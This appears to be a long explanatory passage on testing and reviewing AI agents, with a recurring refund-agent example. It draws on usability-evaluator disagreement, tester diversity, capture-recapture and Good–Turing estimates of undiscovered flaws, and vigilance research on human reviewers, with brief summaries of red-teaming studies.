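- A and B share two of the five flaws they found between them, so their agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.
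- A and C share one of five, which gives 0.2.
- B and C share none of five, which gives 0.

The average is 0.2, so the any-two agreement is 20%.

Nobody knows how many flaws there are in total, so researchers who want to report the share each tester found have to use the number that the testers found between them. As Sauro explains in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, a lone tester would then always score 100%, and two testers who found none of the same flaws would still average at least 50%. Any-two agreement avoids this problem, but Capra (2006) points out in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* that it ignores flaws that nobody found, so testers who all miss the same ones can still agree perfectly.

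### How much usability evaluators disagree

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four recorded sessions. Together, they found 93 problems. All four evaluators found 20% of these, and 46% were found by only one evaluator.

Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93, and no problem appeared in all four selections. Eleven appeared in more than one, but four of those had been noticed in the recordings by no more than two evaluators. People can apparently recognise a problem as serious when they read about it, even if they missed it themselves. Severe problems were easier to notice, but *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), another paper on the study, reports that only 41% of them were found by all four evaluators and 22% were found by just one.

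Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three common usability evaluation methods. Average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators differed in the problems they found, whether the problems were minor or severe. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the differences to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem.

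Sauro later collected 33 results, with a median agreement of 27% and a range from 4% to 75%. The lowest came from the first of the Comparative Usability Evaluations, a series that Rolf Molich began in 1998 to compare what independent teams reported about the same product. Four teams reported 162 problems with a calendar program, and only one problem appeared in all four reports. In most of these evaluations, teams could choose their own methods, tasks and users. Critics considered this a design flaw, but Molich considered it part of the purpose, because evaluators don't agree on how to look for problems.

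A later evaluation in the series, *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), controlled for this by having 19 experienced professionals analyse recordings of five users. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems their group found. They also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in the moderated group and 30% in the unmoderated group got a critical rating from one person and a minor rating from another.

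Agreement tends to be higher when everyone watches the same recordings than when evaluators work under different conditions, where it is typically about 17%. Sauro put the median for studies using the same recordings at 59%, but three of the results came from a paper with only two evaluators per product. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added the results from the 19 professionals and reported that the average had dropped to 48%. This comparison seems to mix a median of 59% with a mean of 48%. If Capra's two groups count as one result, the median of the figures they list falls from 59% to 42%, and the mean falls from 52% to 48%.

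Two developers reading the same trajectories are like evaluators watching the same recordings, so they might share 40 to 50% of their findings. Two teams that each run their own tests would probably share much less. It is fairly safe to infer that the teams would share less than the developers, but the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Do two reports describe the same problem?

To calculate how much testers agree, someone must first decide which reports describe the same flaw. Suppose two testers each report three flaws in the refund agent, and both mention the cancelled refunds. One also writes that the agent leaves out euros, while the other writes that totals are wrong when customers pay in foreign currency. Their agreement is 50% if these count as the same flaw (two shared out of four distinct flaws) and 20% if they don't (one out of five).

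Hornbæk and Frøkjær argued in 2008 that decisions like this largely determine the size of the evaluator effect. They had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and match up the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. The evaluator effect was similar in size whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching, with agreement of about 40%, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems were alike. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggested that there may be no correct way to match problems.

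The matching method also matters. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers had 52 novices match one set of descriptions using four techniques, such as grouping problems that had similar solutions. The techniques produced different groups and different numbers of unique problems. Working with a partner may not help much. In *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), 45 novices merged four lists into one, and those who worked in pairs did not differ significantly from those who worked alone.

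This objection is a good reason to distrust exact percentages, especially since Sauro found only one study that defined when two reports counted as the same. But it doesn't fully explain the effect. Capra had three judges compare every evaluator's report with a single master list of problems, and any-two agreement was still only 37%.

When software has known faults, there is much less room to dispute whether two testers found the same one. In a 1997 experiment by Wood and colleagues, a single tester found 56.5% of the defects on average, and two testers together found 73.0%. Both testers therefore found about 40% of the defects (56.5 + 56.5 − 73.0), so they agreed on roughly 55% of what the pair found (40/73). Even with a fixed list of defects, nearly half of what a pair found came from only one of them.

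### Differences of skill and differences of viewpoint

Two testers may find different sets of flaws because one is more skilled or because they notice different things. If they differ only in skill, the better tester finds nearly everything the other does and more, but if they notice different things, each finds flaws that the other misses.

Capra's study helps separate the two. In it, 21 usability practitioners and 23 graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording of people searching a film website. The master list contained 41 problems, 18 of them severe.

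| | Practitioners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all problems found | 22% | 22% |
| Share of severe problems found | 34% | 33% |
| Any-two agreement within the group | 37% | 37% |
| Quality of the report, from −2.5 to 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Noticed the session leader helping one user | 11 of 21 | 5 of 23 |
| Noticed the session leader helping another user | 7 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The practitioners found no more problems than the students and agreed with each other no more than the students did. Differences in professional experience therefore can't explain the disagreement, although individuals in each group may have differed in skill. Experience did help practitioners support their findings with evidence and notice when the session leader had interfered with the test.

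Some problems were obvious to almost everyone. For instance, 41 of the 44 evaluators reported that a user couldn't find a search box at the bottom of a page. Such problems raised agreement to 37%, compared with about 12% if each evaluator had picked 22% of the problems at random. All 44 also failed to mention that the website offered another way to do the search the users were attempting.

Sauro and colleagues found more evidence of a difference in skill. Four researchers watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight and reported 38 distinct problems. The most experienced researcher, who had observed more than 10,000 sessions, found 26 of them, and the least experienced, who had observed about a hundred, found 17. The other 12 problems that the most experienced researcher missed were found by the remaining three. Four people are too few to show how much experience helps.

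Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show mathematically why a different viewpoint can be so valuable. Let *a* be the probability that one method misses a particular fault, and *b* the probability that a second method misses it. Both probabilities vary from fault to fault. The chance that both methods miss a randomly chosen fault is:

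P(both miss) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + covariance(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to find the faults the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues wrote about procedures, but the same reasoning applies to people.

Suppose half of the refund agent's flaws involve currencies and half involve dates. The first tester misses 10% of the currency flaws and 90% of the date flaws, and so finds half of all flaws. The team can choose between three people as the second tester:

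| Second tester | Misses currency flaws | Misses date flaws | Finds alone | Finds with the first tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, same viewpoint | 10% | 90% | 50% | 59% |
| More skill, same viewpoint | 5% | 45% | 75% | about 80% |
| Same skill, opposite viewpoint | 90% | 10% | 50% | 91% |

The more skilled tester would be the best choice to work alone, but the one with the opposite viewpoint adds more to the team. Real testers rarely differ this sharply, so the gain would usually be smaller. The example also shows that assuming testers miss flaws independently can overestimate how many a team will find. On that assumption, two testers who each find half of the flaws would find 75% together, but the two with the same viewpoint find only 59%.

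### Another tester or another technique?

A team could also look for variety by giving people different techniques. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, Roper, Wood and Miller (1997) had 47 students use three techniques: reading the code, testing functions with selected inputs, and testing every branch of the code. The techniques were about equally effective, and combining them was consistently much more effective than using any one alone.

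But combining techniques usually means combining people as well. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, separate the two using the data from Wood and colleagues:

| Who tested | Defects found |
|---|---|
| One tester | 56.5% |
| Two testers with the same technique | 72.1% |
| Two testers with different techniques | 74.8% |

Adding a second person raised the result by 15.6 percentage points, and giving that person a different technique added only 2.7 more. Afzal and colleagues describe a review of earlier experiments that similarly concluded that combining testers detects more defects than combining techniques. They also note that in the experiment by Wood and colleagues, pairs and groups of three did better than individuals when everyone used the same technique. People using the same technique may design different tests, run the same test differently, or recognise different failures.

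Two testers also spend more hours than one, which could account for some of the gain. Mäntylä and Itkonen's own experiment, with 130 students, allows a fairer comparison. Five testers with two hours each found 71% more defects than one tester who worked without a time limit and took 9.9 hours. However, a larger group produces more duplicate and invalid reports, which someone has to sort out.

Splitting the same hours among more people doesn't always uncover more flaws. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite data on software inspections in which one person reading for four hours found 18% of the defects, while two people reading for two hours each found 16% between them. In teams of five or more, varying the inspection process helped more than adding another inspector. Littlewood and colleagues' model would predict this, since an additional person who inspects in the same way is more likely to repeat what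 others have found.

There is little experimental evidence. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing Technique Experiments*, Gonzalez, Juristo and Vegas examined 14 experiments published between 2000 and May 2013, and only two involved human testers. A second technique may also add more when the system is an agent, because reading a trajectory and examining a model's activations provide very different information. Wood and colleagues only compared techniques for finding defects in the same small programs.

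Another reader may be especially useful for noticing what an agent has left out. Mäntylä and Itkonen describe a study of code review in which people recognised unnecessary statements more than five times as often as missing ones. The refund agent's mistake is also an omission, so a single reader could easily overlook it.

### How red-teamers differ

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes an early red-teaming exercise in which some crowdworkers reused a template that asked for a word starting with a given letter that insulted a given group. They could create a new attack by changing the group or the letter. They earned more by completing more tasks in a given time, so they had little reason to try something harder.

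Effort and success are uneven in more recent competitions too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that contributions to a large public competition followed a Pareto distribution, so a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most of the models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, but fewer people's ideas shaped the findings than these numbers suggest. There was no clear relationship between how many people attacked a model and how often they succeeded. This makes the comparison between models more believable, but it doesn't show that the most active participants tried every important kind of attack.

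*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports a different pattern in a contest with 11 fixed challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 287 solved nothing. Among the 217 active participants, more than half solved at least ten challenges and a third solved all 11. Because so many people solved every challenge, the contest couldn't distinguish between its best players. Some registrants may never have tried, so the number who solved nothing is a poor measure of how many lacked the skill.

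Expertise seems to matter for set challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who used AI to solve security puzzles, which is a different task from red-teaming an AI system. Those who reported high expertise in both AI and security contests generally scored highest. Of those who reported neither, 85% completed at most one challenge. Knowledge of AI could partly make up for a lack of security expertise, since 91% of people with only AI expertise completed several challenges. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended at most two such contests before, so attendance was a poor guide to ability.

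These scores measure how well people solve problems someone else chose, so they can't show whether people from different backgrounds would notice different flaws. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) addresses this question more directly, because its 20 participants belonged to stereotyped groups. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts to get harmful responses from a language model, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

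People with relevant personal experience can evidently produce harmful responses in a short session. But one group's success rate doesn't show whether other people would have found the same harms. A better test would be to give groups with different backgrounds the same model and amount of time, then count the flaws that only one group found. Until researchers run more of these tests, the case for varied backgrounds in red-teaming rests largely on indirect evidence, such as the usability studies and Littlewood and colleagues' model.

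### Disagreement by chance

Two testers with the same skill and viewpoint can still find different flaws in an agent, because it doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose the refund agent has many flaws that each appear in one run out of five. Two testers make identical requests, run each one five times and recognise every failure they see. Each has a 67% chance of seeing any particular flaw (1 − 0.8⁵). The chance that both see it is about 45%, and the chance that at least one does is about 89%. So of the flaws found by at least one tester, about 51% (45/89) will be found by both.

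A team can therefore find out how much its testers differ by having them read the same trajectories separately before comparing notes. If one tester reports the missing euros and another doesn't, the difference can't be due to the agent behaving differently between runs.

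## How can a team estimate what it has missed?

Two testers can compare their lists of flaws in the refund agent to estimate how many they both missed. If the lists barely overlap, there are probably many more to find. Teams often stop testing without making this estimate. For example, *Crowdtesting* (2018) reports that companies that use crowdtesting, where many online workers test the same software, largely guess when to end it.

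### Situations tried and flaws found

A team can measure coverage as the share of relevant situations it has tried or as the share of existing flaws it has found. Suppose a tester lists four quarters, three currency mixes and two refund statuses, then runs the refund agent once on each of the 24 combinations. The tester has covered every situation on the list but may have missed most of the flaws. If a flaw affects only one combination, and appears in only one in five runs of it, the tester has an 80% chance of missing it. The tester may also accept a wrong total or leave an important situation off the list, such as refunds paid as store credit.

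The tester wrote the list of situations and can count them, but nobody has a list of all the flaws, so the team has to estimate how many there are.

### How many testers are enough?

In 1993, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer published a formula for usability testing. If each tester has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and the testers work independently, the share of flaws that *n* testers find between them is:

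share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each tester finds a given flaw with probability *p*, all *n* testers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, five testers miss 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the flaws and find 83%. This is the reasoning behind a common rule that five users are enough for a usability test. *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* (Law and Hvannberg, 2004) describes that rule as disputed.

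The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each tester has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw in the easier half and a 10% chance of finding any given flaw in the harder half. The average is still 30%, but five testers now find 97% of the easy flaws and 41% of the hard ones, which is only 69% overall. They keep finding the same easy flaws, which doesn't make up for the hard ones they miss. With two or more testers, any variation in difficulty makes the formula overestimate the share of flaws found, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that every tester misses a flaw, rises more and more steeply as *p* falls. Its average over easy and hard flaws is therefore higher than its value at the average *p*.

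The effect is large in real data. In the experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, students with two hours to test a text editor each found about 14% of its 54 or so known defects. The formula gives much higher figures for groups of these students than the researchers observed:

| Testers with two hours each | Share found according to the formula | Share found in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
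| 5 | 53% | 36% |
| 10 | 78% | 47% |
| 40 | over 99% | 75% |

A small team will also tend to overestimate *p* if it calculates the value from its own findings. Law and Hvannberg analysed tests of a website for sharing teaching materials, with 17 users in four language groups. The users found 88 problems in total, 41 of which affected only one person, and the average user found 14% of the 88. But the three Slovenian speakers found only 21 problems, and on average each found 56% of those. With *p* = 0.56, the formula gives an estimate that the three had found 91% of all problems, when they had found only 24% of the 88.

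Law and Hvannberg also calculated a corrected *p*, which is lower when many problems affect only one user. For the Slovenian group, the corrected *p* was 0.27, which gives an estimate of 61%, closer but still far too high.

### More testers or more time?

Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment was mainly about how to divide a fixed amount of testing time. In the first year, 79 students had two hours each to test a set of features. The next year, 51 other students tested the same features for as long as they liked, and took 9.87 hours on average. The students worked alone, and the researchers then combined their reports in 10,000 random orders to see what groups of different sizes would have found.

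| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found |
|---|---|---|
| One with no time limit | 9.87 | 11.28 |
| One with two hours | 2 | 7.58 |
| Two with two hours each | 4 | 12.07 |
| Five with two hours each | 10 | 19.32 |

Two students given a total of four hours found slightly more defects than one student who spent nearly ten with no time limit. The researchers suggest that different people notice different defects, that a deadline makes people work faster, and that students without one didn't know when to stop. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The students without a limit also worked unsupervised and reported their own hours, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

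All the students knew how to use a text editor. Mäntylä and Itkonen expect that short sessions would have worked less well with unfamiliar software, because each tester would have spent part of the two hours learning it. The same probably applies to agents that do specialised work. If five people have two hours each and need one of them to understand the shop's accounts, only five of the ten hours are left for testing.

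Larger groups also create more work for whoever reads the reports. The tenth tester added about one new defect, along with 1.4 to 4.4 invalid reports and 4.6 to 10.1 duplicates, depending on the features and the time allowed. The researchers found the best group size using a score that balances the share of defects found against the share of reports that are valid. For the two-hour testers in the table, the best size was 17 if duplicates took no work to handle, and five if each took as much work as an invalid report.

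Duplicates are worth recording, though, because a team can use them to estimate how many flaws remain.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate animal populations by capturing some animals, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how to apply this method, called capture-recapture, to defects. The first tester's findings are the marked animals, and the second tester's findings are the second catch. The estimated total is:

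*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws the two testers found, and *m* is the number both found. Suppose the first tester finds 20 flaws in the refund agent and the second finds 15, with 6 in common. The first tester found 6 of the second tester's 15, or 40%. If those 15 are typical of all the flaws, the first tester's 20 are about 40% of the total, which gives an estimate of 50. The testers know of 29 (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unfound.

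The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Both testers search the same set of flaws, so nobody changes the agent in between.
- They work independently.
- For each tester, every flaw is equally easy to find, although one tester may be better than the other.
- Someone correctly decides which reports describe the same flaw. If a stricter reader accepts only four of the six matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 75.

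Testers who share blind spots find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The opposite happens when testers specialise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2000), a longer analysis of the inspections that Briand and colleagues used, notes that collaboration increases the overlap and specialisation reduces it. The errors can be very large. Suppose pairs like those in the earlier example about currencies and dates test an agent with 100 flaws, and each person finds 50:

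| Pair of testers | Found by both | Known flaws | Estimated total | Estimated flaws remaining | Actual flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same viewpoint | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite viewpoints | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

This estimate would lead the pair that missed the most flaws to think it had nearly finished, while the pair that missed the fewest would think it had most of its work left. A team that chooses testers for their different viewpoints will find more flaws, but its estimate will probably be too high. If everyone on the team has the same blind spot, perhaps because the instructions mention only leaked customer data, the overlap in their findings can't be used to estimate how many wrong totals they missed.

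### How accurate were the estimates in software inspections?

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had separately read requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors into every possible team of a given size, estimated the total number of defects for each team and compared the estimate with the known number.

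Most estimates were too low, which is more harmful than being too high because it encourages teams to stop early. Some methods occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, and one estimate based on three inspectors was 15 times the true number. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the best methods, which account for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%.

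Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it adds to the number of known flaws according to how many of them only one person found:

*N* = *S* + *f*₁ × (*k* − 1) / *k*

Here *S* is the number of different flaws found, *f*₁ is the number that only one person found, and *k* is the number of people. If four testers find 30 flaws and 12 of those appear on only one list, the estimate is 30 + 12 × 3/4, or 39.

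*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reached a more optimistic conclusion about pairs of inspectors. It measured both the size of the errors and how often the estimate would lead to the right decision about inspecting again. In one example, an organisation requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, and they find 20 of 30. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the organisation still correctly decides to move on, because 20 is more than 57% of either total.

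The study simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions. The best method was a version of the two-person formula that corrects for small numbers, which gives 47 instead of 50 in the refund example. It led to better decisions than never inspecting again. But the simulated inspectors worked independently, and their only shared blind spot was that some defects were harder to find than others, so the method may work less well for real pairs.

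*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that software doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, which makes the estimates too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents from a course project, with naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

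The jackknife is a reasonable choice when four or more people read the same agent trajectories, because they are in much the same position as these inspectors. The error would probably be larger than 5% to 16%, since readers of trajectories have more trouble agreeing on what counts as one flaw. The estimate would also cover only flaws visible in those trajectories. If none of them involved euro refunds, the readers could find every visible flaw without learning that the agent leaves out euros.

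### Will the next finding be new?

A team can also estimate how likely its next finding is to be something it hasn't seen before. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of flaws seen exactly once divided by the total number of findings, including repeats:

chance that the next finding is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose the shop collects 200 reports of the refund agent failing and sorts them into 30 different flaws, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 12/200, or 6%. If those 200 failures came from 4,000 requests, the chance that the next request reveals a new flaw is about 12/4,000, or 0.3%. These estimates only work if the team keeps duplicate reports. Deleting them would leave 30 reports of 30 different flaws, and the estimate for the next report would rise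 to 100%.

The Chao1 estimator uses the same counts to give a rough total. It adds *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of known flaws, where *f*₁ is the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If 12 of 30 known flaws appeared once and six appeared twice, the total would be 30 + 144/12, or 42. This is best treated as a minimum, because any number of flaws could be too rare to have been seen.

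*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to automated software testing. It compares a tester to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Each test input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a new path through the program or a new kind of crash. The tester can use the rare species already found to estimate how many others remain. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

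A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer is likely to find next, which may differ greatly from what users will encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using user reports instead. A defect on the sign-in screen then counts for more than ten defects in an obscure menu, because more people run into it. For the refund agent, this means sampling requests from real managers rather than the unusual ones that red-teamers invent.

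The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds only on average. In one of its simulations, a program had 20 equally common defects and users reported 25 encounters with them. The estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a manager who treats a single estimate as a safe limit will often be wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the individual items are. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 independent findings, and within 36 points for 200. Errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a red team with a few dozen findings should still treat its estimate as rough.

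Fixing flaws also makes earlier estimates out of date, because a fix can expose a flaw that was hidden before. While the refund agent was leaving out euro refunds, nobody could see that it would add them up as if they were dollars once it included them. The team should therefore start a new count after each fix.

### Uses with language models

Researchers have recently applied these estimates to language models, but mostly to measure knowledge or variety rather than flaws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the share of facts that appear only once in training data to estimate how often a model will face a question about a fact it never saw. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses methods for counting unseen species to estimate how many theorems a model knows, including those it didn't mention when asked.

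*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) repeatedly samples a model's output and tracks how often something new appears. Its samples come in groups with the same task wording, so neighbouring samples are not independent. The researchers average over 150 random orderings to draw a smooth curve of new discoveries. Teams testing agents will have the same kind of data if they run each request many times. Shuffling the results makes the curve easier to read, but it can't show what a differently worded request would have produced.

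### What does a clean record rule out?

A team that finds no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 runs without a wrong total, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3%. At a failure rate just under 3%, an agent that answers 1,000 requests a day could still get nearly 30 of them wrong.

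The limit also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If they have a 70% chance of recognising each one, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, the limit after 100 clean runs rises to about 4.3%. If they would never notice missing euros, they can learn nothing about that flaw from clean runs, however many they check.

Böhme's approach is another way to interpret a search that finds no failures. The first failure would be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a new species of any kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. To apply this estimate, a team could record the sequence of tools an agent uses in each run and count the sequences it has seen only once. But this works only if every failure would count as a new species. The refund agent can leave out euros while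 using its tools in the usual order, so the team would have to classify the results as well as the sequences.

Neither limit applies directly to red-teamers who choose each prompt in response to the last answer. A red-teamer who fails 100 times may have tried 100 versions of one bad idea, which is much weaker evidence than 100 unrelated attempts. But a skilled red-teamer looks for weak points, so 100 failed attempts could be more reassuring than 100 random requests that found nothing. A team can't tell which is the case from the number of attempts alone. Böhme's fuzzer also adapted to earlier results, and the estimates still improved over time, but it ran for months, while a person may try only a few dozen prompts.

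A similar problem arises when a team keeps changing an agent until it passes. Suppose the refund agent fails in 3% of runs, and a developer makes ten changes that have no effect, running 100 tests after each. There is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten sets will have no failures. If the developer reports only that set, the agent will seem to have met the 3% limit.

The team could instead let red-teamers adapt as they like, then freeze the agent and test it on a separate random sample of real requests. The 3/*n* limit would apply to that sample, and to future requests as long as they resemble those from which the sample was drawn.

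## What do fatigue and rare flaws do to attention?

Someone has to check the runs in that random sample. If the refund agent seldom fails, they may read hundreds of correct totals before they reach a wrong one. Psychologists have studied similar work by radar operators, radiologists and baggage screeners since the 1940s. They separate several problems that people often lump together as fatigue:

| Problem | When it arises | Example |
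|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | After a period of monitoring | A reviewer who would have caught the missing euros at nine o'clock overlooks them at ten |
| Rare-target effect | When nearly everything the person checks is fine | A reviewer expects every total to be right and accepts a doubtful one |
| Satisfaction of search | After a first find in the same material | A reviewer notices the missing euros and misses the cancelled refunds in the same run |
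| Emotional strain | When the material or the task is upsetting | A red-teamer spends the day getting a model to insult people |

The attention experiments described here used clocks, letters, photographs and X-rays instead of trajectories, so applying them to agents is an inference.

### Attention during a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of their job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. During a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern.

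A person may miss more targets because their sensitivity falls, meaning they get worse at telling targets from everything else. Their criterion may also become stricter, meaning they want more evidence before they report a target. A tired reviewer might fail to notice that the refund agent has lost 110 rows, or might notice and assume there was a good reason. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one analysis linked the decline in detection to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies using the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

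Researchers still disagree about the cause:

- Depletion theories hold that attention is a limited supply, and that demanding work uses it up faster than it recovers.
- Underload theories hold that the work is so dull that people start to respond automatically and their minds wander.
- Resource-control theory holds that the supply stays the same, but people lose control over it and spend more of it on unrelated thoughts.
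- Opportunity-cost and motivational theories hold that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and the task gradually loses.

The evidence is mixed on whether attention declines because of depletion or boredom. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell further when a task used both spatial and verbal memory than when it used only one, as depletion theories predict. But Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if people have simply run out of attention. They conclude that no single theory accounts for all the findings. The cause matters when planning reviews, because the natural remedy is rest for depletion but more varied or meaningful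 work for boredom.

How well this research applies depends on the reviewer's job. Hemmerich and colleagues compare vigilance to driving down an empty highway, and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Approving an agent's requests one by one, when nearly all of them are harmless, calls for vigilance. Tracing a wrong total back through a trajectory calls for sustained attention, so Mackworth's results are a weaker guide to performance there. Neither job matches his clock task exactly, because approval requests and trajectories stay available until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference between vigilance experiments, where signals come and go, and screening, where screeners can look at an image until they choose to move on.

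### Why people miss rare flaws

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even with unlimited time. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of displays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. They chose 100 mammograms, half with a visible cancer. Over nine months, they slipped these into the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists, which raised the share of cancers in that workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the specialists read all 100 in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

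The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the specialists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because people would presumably try harder when they believed the patients were real.

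Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts of agent runs, of which 10 are flawed, and its reviewers perform like these specialists:

| Average result | With the clinic's error rates | With the laboratory's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed transcripts found | 7 | 8.8 |
| Flawed transcripts missed | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance of finding all ten | 3% | 28% |
| Sound transcripts flagged by mistake | 1,998 | 2,697 |

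The chance of finding all ten assumes each miss is independent. The last row uses the specialists' false alarm rates, 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the clinic's rate, someone would have to check 2,005 flagged transcripts to find the 7 that contain a real flaw, though reviewers of transcripts may raise far fewer false alarms.

The example also shows how a team could overrate its reviewers. If it tests them on transcripts of which half are flawed, it may see them miss 12% of the flawed ones and expect the same rate in daily work, where they miss 30%. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues on short maths solutions probably has this problem, because most of the solutions contained an error.

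### Reluctance to report

People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Time limits made no significant difference, although time pressure may affect which tests people choose.

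The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

People who received feedback after every item became even more reluctant to report a target. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another, and put more borderline cases into one category as it became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who rates how evasive an agent's reasoning sounds might, after a month of honest agents, flag explanations that they would have accepted on the first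 day.

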